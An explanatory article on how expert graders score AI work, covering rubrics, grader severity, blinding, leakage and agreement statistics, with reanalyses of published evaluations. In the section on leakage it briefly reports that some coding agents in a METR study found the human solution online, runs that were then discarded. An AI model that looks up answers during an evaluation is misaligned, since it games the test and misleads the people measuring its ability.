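# Blinded expert scoring of AI work: agreement between graders, bias and leakage

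## Expert scoring of AI work and what can go wrong with it

In blinded expert scoring, people who know a field score reports, computer code, diagnoses or research plans without knowing who or what produced them. Many claims about what AI systems can do are based on these scores. When a company announces that its model matches professionals at their own jobs, the evidence often comes from experts who compared the model's work with the professionals' work and judged which was better.

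Expert scores contain human error, and hiding the source of the work removes only some of it. Suppose a consulting firm wants to know whether an AI system's reports are as good as its analysts'. For each of 50 questions about markets, one of its analysts writes a report and the AI system writes another. Two outside experts, Okafor and Lind, act as graders and score all 100 reports from 0 to 10. Each report is an item, meaning one piece of work to score.

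### Why an answer key will not do

An answer key works when all the right answers look alike, so answers to more open questions are harder to check. *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of AI systems on expert-level science, has one set of questions whose answers are a number, an expression or a short phrase, which a computer can match to a key. Its research questions are too open for that.

In *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) calls an answer open-text when no key can list every acceptable version of it. Nagl describes a case in which the answer to one question decides whether a second arises, such as whether a contract exists and then who broke it. A writer who argues soundly that there was no contract never reaches the second question. A grader using a key drawn from a model answer that did reach it would deduct marks for leaving out half the analysis. German examination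 law forbids this, since an examiner may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong. A lawyer therefore has to judge whether the solution is defensible.

Programmers write automatic tests for code, but these tests usually come from one programmer's solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do. *sudo L7* (2026), a set of 60 software tasks, scores against written criteria for much the same reason, since a hidden test suite would require every valid solution to pass the same narrow checks. Tests are also poorly suited to prose. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, gives a program's documentation as an example of something that matters to users but is hard to write a test for. A research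 plan offers even less to check against, because no one has run the research yet.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) points out that expert graders of business cases can differ over what an acceptable answer must contain and how much credit a partial answer earns. Its three graders each wrote their own scoring guide before they scored anything.

### Rubric, verdict or comparison

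A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points attached. For *The AI Productivity Index*, Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) had bankers, lawyers, consultants and doctors write each criterion as a plain statement that a response either meets or fails. One banking task asks for the investors' yearly return if they sell a company in 2028, and any figure from 29.49% to 30.09% meets its first criterion. Points can also be given for intermediate steps, as in the research questions in *FrontierScience*, which carry ten points each, with seven counting as a success. The tasks in *sudo L7* have a median of 22 criteria, and each comes with notes from its author for the grader on what is true of the code and where to look.

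Narrow criteria like these are simple enough that Bencheck and colleagues, like *FrontierScience*, leave the scoring to an AI judge, a language model that scores work in place of a person or alongside one. Other rating scales leave far more to the reader's judgment. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten researchers rated whole papers from 1 to 5 on each of several qualities.

Experts can grade work by passing or failing it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, either accepted each code change or requested further work, much as they do in their ordinary reviewing. This format is appealing because it matches a decision people really make, but it gives the same mark to work that nearly passes and work that is far from passing. METR therefore also asked the maintainers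 how far along each change was, from 0 to 100%, and their reasons for any rejection.

In a comparison, the grader sees two pieces of work side by side, without labels, and picks the better one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations, gave experts a work request, its background files and two or more finished pieces of work to rank. The summary figure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the AI's work came out ahead. Many people find it easier to pick the better of two reports than to decide whether one of them is a 6 or a 7. But a win rate is relative, so if Okafor prefers the AI's report to the analyst's on 30 of the 50 questions, both sets may be excellent or both may be useless. Nagl adds that a preference alone gives no reasons, and no grade that would still hold if the work were compared with something else.

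### The parts of a score

Okafor gives report 17 a score of 7. Lind gives it a 4. The gap makes sense once the score is a sum of four parts:

score = true quality + grader severity + the grader's reaction to that item + noise

True quality is how well the report would serve the client who needs it. Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others. Lind, for example, takes a point off every report. A reaction is one grader's response to a particular report. Lind distrusts the forecasting method in report 17, while Okafor rather likes it. Noise is everything else that affects the score, such as tiredness, a skipped page or a toss-up between two scores. In a real study nobody sees these parts separately, but the values here are invented, so a table can show each one.

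| Part | Okafor | Lind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Severity | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Reaction to report 17 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Noise | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Score | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

Averaging two experts' scores tends to give a more accurate result than using either score alone, because errors particular to one grader tend to cancel out the other's. The typical error left in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of graders. If one grader's own errors are typically about one point, they leave the average of two graders off by about 0.7 points and the average of four off by about 0.5.

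Averaging over more graders does not reduce the errors they share. Suppose that experts in this field dislike the smooth, even tone of the AI's reports and each take a point off for it. The deduction is part of the reaction term, but every expert has the same reaction, so an average over two hundred experts still contains the full deduction. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab that splits scores in much the same way, states that "Bias is not noise." The term "true score" can also mislead here. Classical test theory, the older statistics of exam marking, defines it as the average over endless repetitions of the scoring. By that definition, the shared deduction is part of the report's true score, and repeating the scoring will not expose it.

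For the firm's question, how the AI's reports compare with the analysts' matters more than the score of any single report. Lind's severity therefore does no harm as long as Lind reads all 100 reports, because it takes the same point off both groups. If the firm had saved money by sending the AI's reports to Lind and the analysts' to Okafor, two equally good sets would have scored 1.5 points apart. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) warn of this confusion in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. They insist that graders score some of the same items, because otherwise no statistical model can separate the effect of a harsh grader from that of a weak system. Severity also cancels out when a grader compares reports side by side, but it can decide the result when there is a pass mark. With the mark at 6, Okafor passes report 17 and Lind fails it.

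Adding reports and adding graders reduce different errors. The AI may have been lucky in which 50 questions were chosen, and even a hundred graders wouldn't correct for that, so the fix is to add reports on new questions. But if Lind alone dislikes the AI's tone, that lowers Lind's score on every report the AI writes. Another 500 reports wouldn't reduce the effect, but more graders would. With only one score per grader per report, a grader's reaction to a particular report can't be separated from noise. To separate them, Lind would have to score report 17 again, ideally after forgetting it.

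The four-part sum is a simplification. It leaves out what Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call centrality, the habit of using only the middle of the scale. A grader who gives every report a 4, 5 or 6 may be neither harsh nor lenient on average, but their scores still understate the difference between the best and worst reports. The sum also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Their preferred model, the many-facet Rasch model, avoids both problems by using the odds that a report gets a given score rather than the score just below. The logarithm of those odds equals the report's quality, minus the difficulty of the criterion, minus the grader's severity, minus a threshold for where that grader separates the two scores. The thresholds account for a grader's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, so the habit doesn't distort the estimate of quality.

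### What the terms mean for the 100 reports

Reliability is how far the 100 scores would stay the same if other competent experts had done the scoring. Severity, private reactions and noise all reduce it, and agreement coefficients, which compare one grader's scores with another's, are the usual way to estimate it. Validity is how far the scores support the conclusion that the firm draws from them. People confuse the two because scores that are mostly noise lack both. But reliable scores can still lead to a wrong conclusion. If every expert takes the same point off for tone, new experts will reproduce the scores, and the firm will still wrongly conclude that its analysts write better reports.

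Validity also depends on how much the firm claims. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a relation between evidence and a claim, so the same scores can support a modest claim well and an ambitious one badly. Okafor and Lind's scores are direct evidence of how experts rate the AI's reports on these 50 questions. They are weaker evidence about next year's questions, and very weak evidence about whether the AI could do an analyst's job, which includes talking to clients and working out what the question is. No statistic computed from the scores alone can settle how well they support these broader claims, so *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo) describes validity as something evaluators build up from several kinds of evidence.

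Bias is a steady error in one direction, like the point off for tone. Agreement between graders doesn't show whether they are biased, though people often confuse bias with noise and so take disagreement as a sign of bias and agreement as a sign of fairness. Okafor and Lind can disagree about every report without favouring either half, and they can also agree perfectly while both being unfair to the AI.

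Blinding means withholding from a grader a specific fact that could sway the score, in this case whether an analyst or the AI wrote the report. Anonymity, which means removing names and labels, is one way to blind a grader, but it can fail. Even if the firm deletes every author line, Lind may still recognise the AI by its tone. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, the organisers removed templates, fonts and layouts from the human papers as well as names. Patwardhan and colleagues cleaned the file names but left style and content unchanged, and they concede that experts may have guessed which model wrote each piece.

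A report that describes grading as "blinded" should also say what was hidden from the grader. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a lecturer covered the students' names on exam papers and, as a separate rule, finished marking before looking at any of the AI's marks. The first precaution hid who wrote each paper and the second hid the other grader's judgment of it, and either could have failed without the other.

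Leakage is the passing of tasks, answers or results to a model, participant or grader who should not have them. Like a failure of blinding, it puts information in the wrong place, but the damage differs. If Lind learns that the AI wrote report 17, the score may be wrong. If the AI finds an analyst's report on the same question online and reworks it, Okafor and Lind may correctly give the result an 8, but the firm would be wrong to conclude that the AI can write such a report unaided. METR found that some coding agents had found the human programmer's solution on the web, and it threw out those runs. Bencheck and colleagues keep their 400 test cases private to prevent this. Both failures occur if Lind sees Okafor's scores before giving any, and their agreement then no longer counts as two opinions.

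### Three safeguards

Blinded outside graders have no stake in the result and do not know which work came from the AI, so their hopes or prejudices about the source should not affect the scores. A second reviewer checks the same item to catch the first grader's mistakes, harshness and odd reactions. An automated check tests the work with a test suite, a laboratory instrument or an AI judge to catch faults that a reader can miss, such as code that does not run or a total that does not add up.

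Evaluators often combine automatic tests with expert scoring. In its 2026 review of code changes, METR first ran the AI's changes through automatic tests, then sent the ones that passed to maintainers without saying whether a person or an AI had written each change.

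## How agreement between graders is measured

Okafor and Lind have now read all 100 of the consulting firm's reports. Suppose they mark each one as fit or unfit to send to a client, besides scoring it from 0 to 10. The simplest measure of their agreement is raw agreement, the share of reports on which their verdicts match. If their verdicts match on 90 reports, raw agreement is 90%.

Raw agreement on the 0-to-10 scores needs a rule for near misses, since two careful readers will often differ by a point. One common rule divides the gap between the two scores by the length of the scale and subtracts the result from one. Okafor's 7 and Lind's 4 for report 17 then count as 0.7 of an agreement. This rule is generous, because two people picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average about 64% agreement.

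Raw agreement is how often a second expert would reach the same verdict as the first. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would have happened by chance even if neither expert had read the reports.

### Subtracting chance

Most of the alternatives share one form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that chance agreement is derived from a model of how graders would assign verdicts if nothing about the items guided them, and that different coefficients use different models.

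Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders whose verdicts have no order, such as pass and fail. It corrects for the agreement expected if each grader kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. If one grader passes 60% of the reports and the other passes 70%, they would both pass a report 42% of the time by chance and both fail it 12% of the time, so chance agreement is 54%. With raw agreement of 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. Fleiss' kappa works for larger panels and calculates chance agreement from a single pass rate pooled across all graders.

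Plain kappa is a poor fit for scores that have an order, because a 1 against a 2 costs as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by attaching a penalty to each pair of scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty can be the gap itself or the square of the gap. With squared gaps, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

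Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but researchers calculate the expected disagreement from pairs drawn from all graders' pooled scores. They also choose how to measure the distance between two scores. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so it suits large projects in which nobody scores everything. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), at least two of 52 AI experts rated how far current systems could automate each work task on a long list, and alpha was 0.539. The organisers also requested extra reviews to keep each task's ratings close together, which would have raised alpha if they calculated it afterwards.

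Gwet's AC1 is based on a different assumption about chance agreement. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that graders guess only on some items, and that a guess between two verdicts is equally likely to be either one. Gwet estimated the amount of guessing from how evenly the graders use the two verdicts. If p is the pass rate averaged over the graders, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. AC1 is for unordered verdicts, and its weighted version, AC2, is for ordered ones. *PrivDev* (2026), a study of privacy labels for software data, shows how to calculate AC2 using the same squared gaps as weighted kappa.

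### When scores are numbers

For numerical scores the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from a sum much like the four-part one for report 17, except that private reactions and noise form a single remainder. Writing V for variance, the usual measure of spread, and V(items) for the spread in quality between items:

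ICC for one grader = V(items) / [V(items) + V(severity) + V(remainder)]

ICC for the average of k graders = V(items) / [V(items) + (V(severity) + V(remainder)) / k]

Suppose V is 4 for the firm's reports, 1 for severity and 3 for the remainder. The ICC is then 4/8, or 0.50, for one grader's scores, 4/6, or 0.67, for the average of two graders, and 0.80 for the average of four. People often quote the ICC for an average as if it described a single expert, which makes each expert look more dependable than they are. The right figure depends on whether the firm will act on one expert's score or on an average.

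Pearson's, the ordinary correlation coefficient, is unsuitable here. If Lind scored every report exactly three points below Okafor, their scores would correlate perfectly even though they never agreed. That gap would lower the ICC above. A researcher who cares only about the order of the reports, and who has every grader read all of them, can drop severity from the formula, which raises the ICC for one grader to 4/7, or 0.57.

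An ICC also depends on how much the graded items vary in quality. If the firm's reports were all of similar quality, so that V(items) was 1 instead of 4, the same two graders making the same errors would have an ICC of 0.20. Li and colleagues saw something like this with AI judges. The judges' scores looked highly reliable when pooled across six test sets, but their agreement dropped sharply on the sets that asked for an opinion on the quality of open-ended writing.

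| Measure | Kind of score | Number of graders |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any, with a rule for near misses | Any |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered verdicts | Two |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered verdicts | Any |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scores | Two |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a chosen distance | Any, with gaps allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 (AC2) | Unordered (ordered) | Any |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Any |

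Some of these measures overlap. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that weighted kappa is an estimate of the ICC when disagreements are weighted by the squared gap between scores. The hard choice is usually between kappa and AC1, because one can show high agreement and the other low agreement on the same verdicts.

### The prevalence problem

Suppose Okafor and Lind grade two batches of 100 reports. Nearly every report in the first batch is fit to send, and about half are in the second. In each batch they disagree on ten reports, with each grader passing five that the other fails.

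| | Mostly good batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 88 | 45 |
| Both fail | 2 | 45 |
| Only Okafor passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only Lind passes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 87% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 13% | 50% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the mostly good batch, each grader passes 93 reports. Two graders who passed 93% of reports at random would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 of them, or 87%. Okafor and Lind exceeded that by three points out of a possible 13. With AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or 13%, so they exceeded it by 77 points out of a possible 87. In the mixed batch, both calculations give the same chance agreement, so the coefficients are also the same.

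Many statisticians call the low kappa a paradox. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that Cohen's chance term is calculated from all the verdicts, as though every one had been a guess. That is an odd assumption to make about two experts who read 100 reports. A chapter by Gwet on the AgreeStat website presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to an unstable kappa. Kappa's instability does make it hard to rely on. If Okafor and Lind had both passed the two reports that they both failed, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would drop from 0.23 to −0.05. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

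Kappa's defenders reply that there is no paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* quotes the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who observe that high reliability is very hard to get when the subjects are much alike. The ICC of 0.20 for reports of similar quality shows the same effect in numerical scores. The low kappa also matches what the firm would see if it hired experts to catch bad reports. In the mostly good batch, 12 reports received a fail from at least one grader, but only two received a fail from both. Okafor and Lind may be fine judges in general, but their verdicts on this batch give the firm little idea which reports to hold back.

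AC1 also has a weakness, which seems to me more serious for readers who take the number at face value. Menzner and Leidner warn that AC1 can be positive even when graders' verdicts are unrelated. The effect is large in the mostly good batch. Two graders who each passed 93% of reports at random would get an AC1 of 0.85, and Okafor and Lind's 0.89 is barely above that.

The two coefficients make different assumptions about what graders do when they are not judging, so neither is a corrected version of the other. Menzner and Leidner therefore advise researchers to choose one before seeing the results, and to publish raw agreement, the pass rates and at least one other coefficient beside it. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the four counts at the top of the table provide most of this information in one line.

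A long rubric can inflate agreement without anyone noticing. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Viewers will disagree about which animals it shows, but they will all agree that it doesn't show a horse, cow or goat. Adding those animals to the list therefore raises average agreement without making anyone better at telling rabbits from ducks. Likewise, if the firm adds ten criteria that any competent report meets, average agreement per criterion goes up. Easy matches are sometimes useful, though. When an engineer inspects an aircraft and leaves nearly every defect box unticked, it is useful to know that a colleague agrees those defects are absent.

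### Expert verdicts on reviews of scientific papers

The two coefficients differ just as much in real data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct and clearly stated. The criticisms came from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms, giving 908 pairs of verdicts.

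| | Points from human reviews | Points from AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Points with two verdicts | 568 | 340 |
| Both experts say correct | 470 | 273 |
| Both say incorrect | 11 | 25 |
| Experts split | 87 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The counts in the middle rows are calculated from the published percentages and the number of points that went on to the study's next question, which experts answered only for points they had called correct. Kappas calculated from these counts match the published ones.

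Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between kappa and AC1 to the familiar kappa paradox and use AC1 as their main figure. But AC1 doesn't show how little the experts agreed about errors in the human points. Of the 98 human points that at least one expert called incorrect, both experts called 11 incorrect. If the experts had labelled points at random, calling 90% correct as they did on average, AC1 would have been 0.79, compared with the 0.81 the study found.

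The AI points have almost the same raw agreement and AC1, but kappa is four times as high because both experts called 25 points incorrect, out of 67 that at least one called incorrect. It seems that a second scientist was more likely to notice when an AI reviewer got something wrong. AC1 alone would not reveal this difference. However, the numbers are small and come from only 27 papers, so a few unusual pairs of experts could account for much of it.

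*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Fleiss' kappa was negative even though expert reviewers gave the same verdict 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of invented facts. The reviewers checked 449 AI answers, 82 of which had more than one reviewer. The study attributes the negative kappa to the paradox too. But a negative kappa means that reviewers agreed less often than random verdicts with the same pass rate would have, so those who flagged invented facts mostly flagged them in different answers. With so few answers scored more than once, this could be chance, but it is no evidence that the reviewers could find invented facts reliably.

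### GDPval's 70.8%

Agreement is harder to measure in GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and professional work, because its verdicts have three levels. The published results cover 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues had each AI model attempt every task three times, and three professionals from the relevant occupation compared each unlabelled attempt with the human's work, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. A comparison took over an hour on average.

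A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂:

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Two graders score 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues average these scores over all pairs of graders for each piece of work, then over the pieces, and get 70.8% for human graders. Because some pairs earn half credit, this isn't quite the share of comparisons on which two professionals gave the same verdict.

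How much of the 70.8% could be luck depends on how often each verdict occurs. Assume that the AI loses 50% of comparisons, ties 10% and wins 40%, which is close to the record of the best model in the test. For two graders who give verdicts at random in those proportions:

- A win meets a loss 40% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.4), at a cost of 1 each time, which adds 0.40.
- A tie meets a loss 10% of the time, at a cost of 0.5, which adds 0.05.
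- A tie meets a win 8% of the time, at a cost of 0.5, which adds 0.04.

The average gap is 0.49, so chance agreement is 51%. Corrected for chance, agreement is (0.708 − 0.51) / 0.49, or about 0.40. Most of the models did worse than the best one, which makes the results lopsided and raises chance agreement. With 60% losses, 10% ties and 30% wins, the corrected figure falls to 0.35.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders agree most about the weakest models. They explain that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. A low win rate would raise raw agreement even among graders who had not looked at the work. For a model that loses 80% of comparisons, ties 5% and wins 15%, verdicts drawn at random in those proportions would give 71% agreement.

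Patwardhan and colleagues write that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because their graders' scores are ordered. This is right for the plain kappas, which give no credit for a near miss, but not for alpha, which works with any distance a researcher chooses, including the absolute difference that GDPval already uses. Weighted kappa, which also handles ordered scores, has existed since 1968, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, lists AC2 for such scores. Weighted kappa would have been awkward because it is built for one fixed pair of graders, and GDPval needed different professionals for each of 44 occupations. Alpha doesn't require a fixed pair, and it can be calculated from GDPval's agreement figure of 0.708. Subtracting that figure from one gives an observed disagreement of 0.292. Dividing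 this by the expected disagreement of 0.49 and subtracting the result from one gives the same 0.40, apart from a tiny adjustment for sample size.

The paper used the figure mainly as a point of comparison for an automated grader on the same work, and the missing correction matters less for that purpose. It matters more to someone who takes 71% to mean that professionals mostly agree. An agreement of 0.40 is well above chance, but it leaves a lot of room for two professionals to reach different verdicts.

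Ties can also distort a comparison between raw and chance-corrected agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 AI judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. For example, 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance alone can't explain so wide a gap, because Norman and colleagues describe the verdicts as evenly spread over the first answer, the second answer and a tie, which would put chance agreement near a third and kappa near 0.78. More likely, their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them, so the two figures describe different sets of comparisons.

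### The Remote Labor Index's 94.4%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement between graders above 90%, which looks far stronger than GDPval's figure. The researchers gave AI agents the briefs for 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and video. Three graders compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The agents passed between 0.8% and 2.5% of projects.

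The paper reports agreement of 94.4% for these verdicts. According to an appendix, the organisers kept revising the instructions and auditing the graders until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects, and the final instructions produced the 94.4%.

When so few projects pass, graders can easily reach that number. A grader who failed every project without looking at it would agree 97.5% of the time with a colleague who passed 2.5% of them, but kappa for the pair would be zero. Kappa was also zero in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, where one of two graders gave the most common verdict every time.

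The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well the Remote Labor Index graders agreed on projects that received at least one vote to pass. The estimate assumes that the 94.4% agreement figure refers to pass-or-fail votes, that three graders voted on every project, and that later checks overturned few results. A two-to-one vote puts two of the three pairs of graders in disagreement, so disagreement in 5.6% of pairs means a split vote on 8.4% of projects. The average pass rate over the six agents was only 1.75%. On these assumptions, the majority failed about four in five of the projects that received any vote to pass, and kappa would be between 0.14 and 0.36.

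None of this means the low pass rate is wrong. Many failures were obvious, with about 18% of the agents' submissions containing corrupted files and 36% incomplete. Two of the researchers also re-examined 50 random projects and found no good work that graders had rejected, so the rate of such mistakes is at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence. That upper bound is more than twice the best agent's pass rate, so although the check rules out a large error, the true pass rate could still be double the reported one.

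The 94.4% agreement is decent evidence that these agents failed nearly everything, but weak evidence that graders could agree on which projects deserve to pass. Agreement on passes matters more as agents improve, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

Their other set of verdicts better shows how graders handle close calls. When graders judged which of two agents' submissions was better, or whether they were equal, they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.36, close to GDPval's. Graders chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were between a preference and a tie. If that 5.9% is a share of pairs of graders, GDPval's formula would give 76% agreement for the same verdicts.

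### "Substantial" agreement

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word, usually from the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, and offered them as a useful guideline. The boundaries mean little in a case like GDPval's, where the corrected figure of 0.40 is "fair" but would be "moderate" with a slightly different guess about the number of ties.

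Landis and Koch also designed their scale for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the scale inappropriate for AC1, whose values can't be compared with kappa's. Kim and colleagues apply it to both, so the same 568 pairs of verdicts on human review points show "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

*Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in children's teeth, notes that there is no accepted scale for interpreting AC1 yet, and that agreement good enough for psychology or sociology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work. The agreement the consulting firm needs also depends on how it uses the scores. A kappa of 0.40 may be enough to compare the AI with the analysts over hundreds of reports, because many of the graders' errors will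 average out. The same kappa would be too low to justify letting Lind alone decide whether report 17 goes to the client.

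## Why experts disagree and how many graders are needed

An agreement coefficient of 0.40 shows that graders often differ, but not why. The consulting firm needs to know the reason because hiring more graders fixes only some kinds of disagreement.

### Four sources of disagreement

The simplest source of disagreement is carelessness. A tired grader skips an appendix or types a 5 instead of a 6. In the four-part sum for report 17, carelessness counts as noise. Researchers can detect it with items that have an obvious answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses, including a few identical pairs. Anyone who rated those as different was probably not reading. When graders pass or fail work, researchers can similarly use known-good controls, meaning work already accepted as good.

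Differences in severity between graders can be tiny or large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that pairs of trained human graders differed in average severity by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems for language teaching, severity accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in people's ratings of the quality of the test's own tasks and criteria. Training on a shared scale probably explains some of this difference.

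Competent graders can also read an unclear rubric in different ways. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six diabetes specialists rated written advice for patients. The organisers had to clarify two of the criteria during the rating. They told the specialists that an answer could follow guidelines without citing one, and that a good explanation shouldn't lose marks for lacking next steps if the patient hadn't asked for any.

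Experts sometimes disagree because of a gap in the item rather than in the rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for questions without such problems. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds. Adding the missing facts might help only a little, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

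Graders who read carefully and understand the rubric can still apply different professional standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, the criterion covering how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI. This psychiatrist explained in an interview that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

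A stricter rubric could have settled the matter by requiring the reminder, but the organisers would then have chosen one psychiatrist's standard over another's. Graders will usually accept a correction if they have misread a criterion, but if they disagree with it, they will either object or apply a standard they don't believe in. The psychiatrists had already spent a 90-minute session going through the scales and comparing practice scores. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would have helped and worry that it would have replaced independent judgment with conformity. They may be right, but they held only one session, so the study can't show how much of the gap a second would have closed.

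### What a complete set of scores can show

Okafor and Lind each scored all 100 of the firm's reports, and Okafor's scores were 1.5 points higher on average. If the gap is about 1.5 points on every report, Lind is the more severe grader. The average gap would be the same if it were three points on 25 reports that use a forecasting method Lind distrusts and one point on the other 75. In that case, much of the gap comes from a disagreement about forecasting. The firm can tell these cases apart only because both graders scored every report.

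With a complete set of scores for each criterion, the location of the gaps points to their source:

| Source | Where the gaps appear | If the same grader scores the item again |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Scattered, even on easy items | The score often changes |
| Severity | On nearly all items, in one direction | The score stays much the same |
| Unclear rubric | On particular criteria | The score may change with the reading |
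| Professional standards | On items that raise the disputed question | The score stays much the same |

The last two rows can look alike in the scores, so the firm would also have to ask Okafor and Lind for their reasons, as Jafari and colleagues did in their interviews.

This analysis is harder when few graders score each case. In HealthBench, the source of the physicians' verdicts, most cases had only two graders from a pool of 186. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to physicians' severity, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and inconsistency from one occasion to the next. This overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the quality of each answer, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers. Two physicians gave opposite verdicts about 22% of the time,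 which implies that disagreement makes up roughly 60% of the variance. The finding that severity matters little is more secure, because removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual scoring habits lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Agreement with oneself

To separate Lind's reactions from noise, the firm would still have to ask Lind to score some of the reports again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, graders saw some pairs of responses a second time after a long delay, with the order reversed.

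The result changes what the firm should do. In the earlier example, the variance was 4 for the reports' quality and 3 for reactions and noise together. If all 3 comes from noise, Lind's first and second scores will correlate at 4/7, or 0.57. If 2 comes from reactions and 1 from noise, they will correlate at 6/7, or 0.86. Okafor and Lind would agree equally poorly in both cases, but in the first the firm should look for tired graders or a confusing form, while in the second it has two careful experts with different views.

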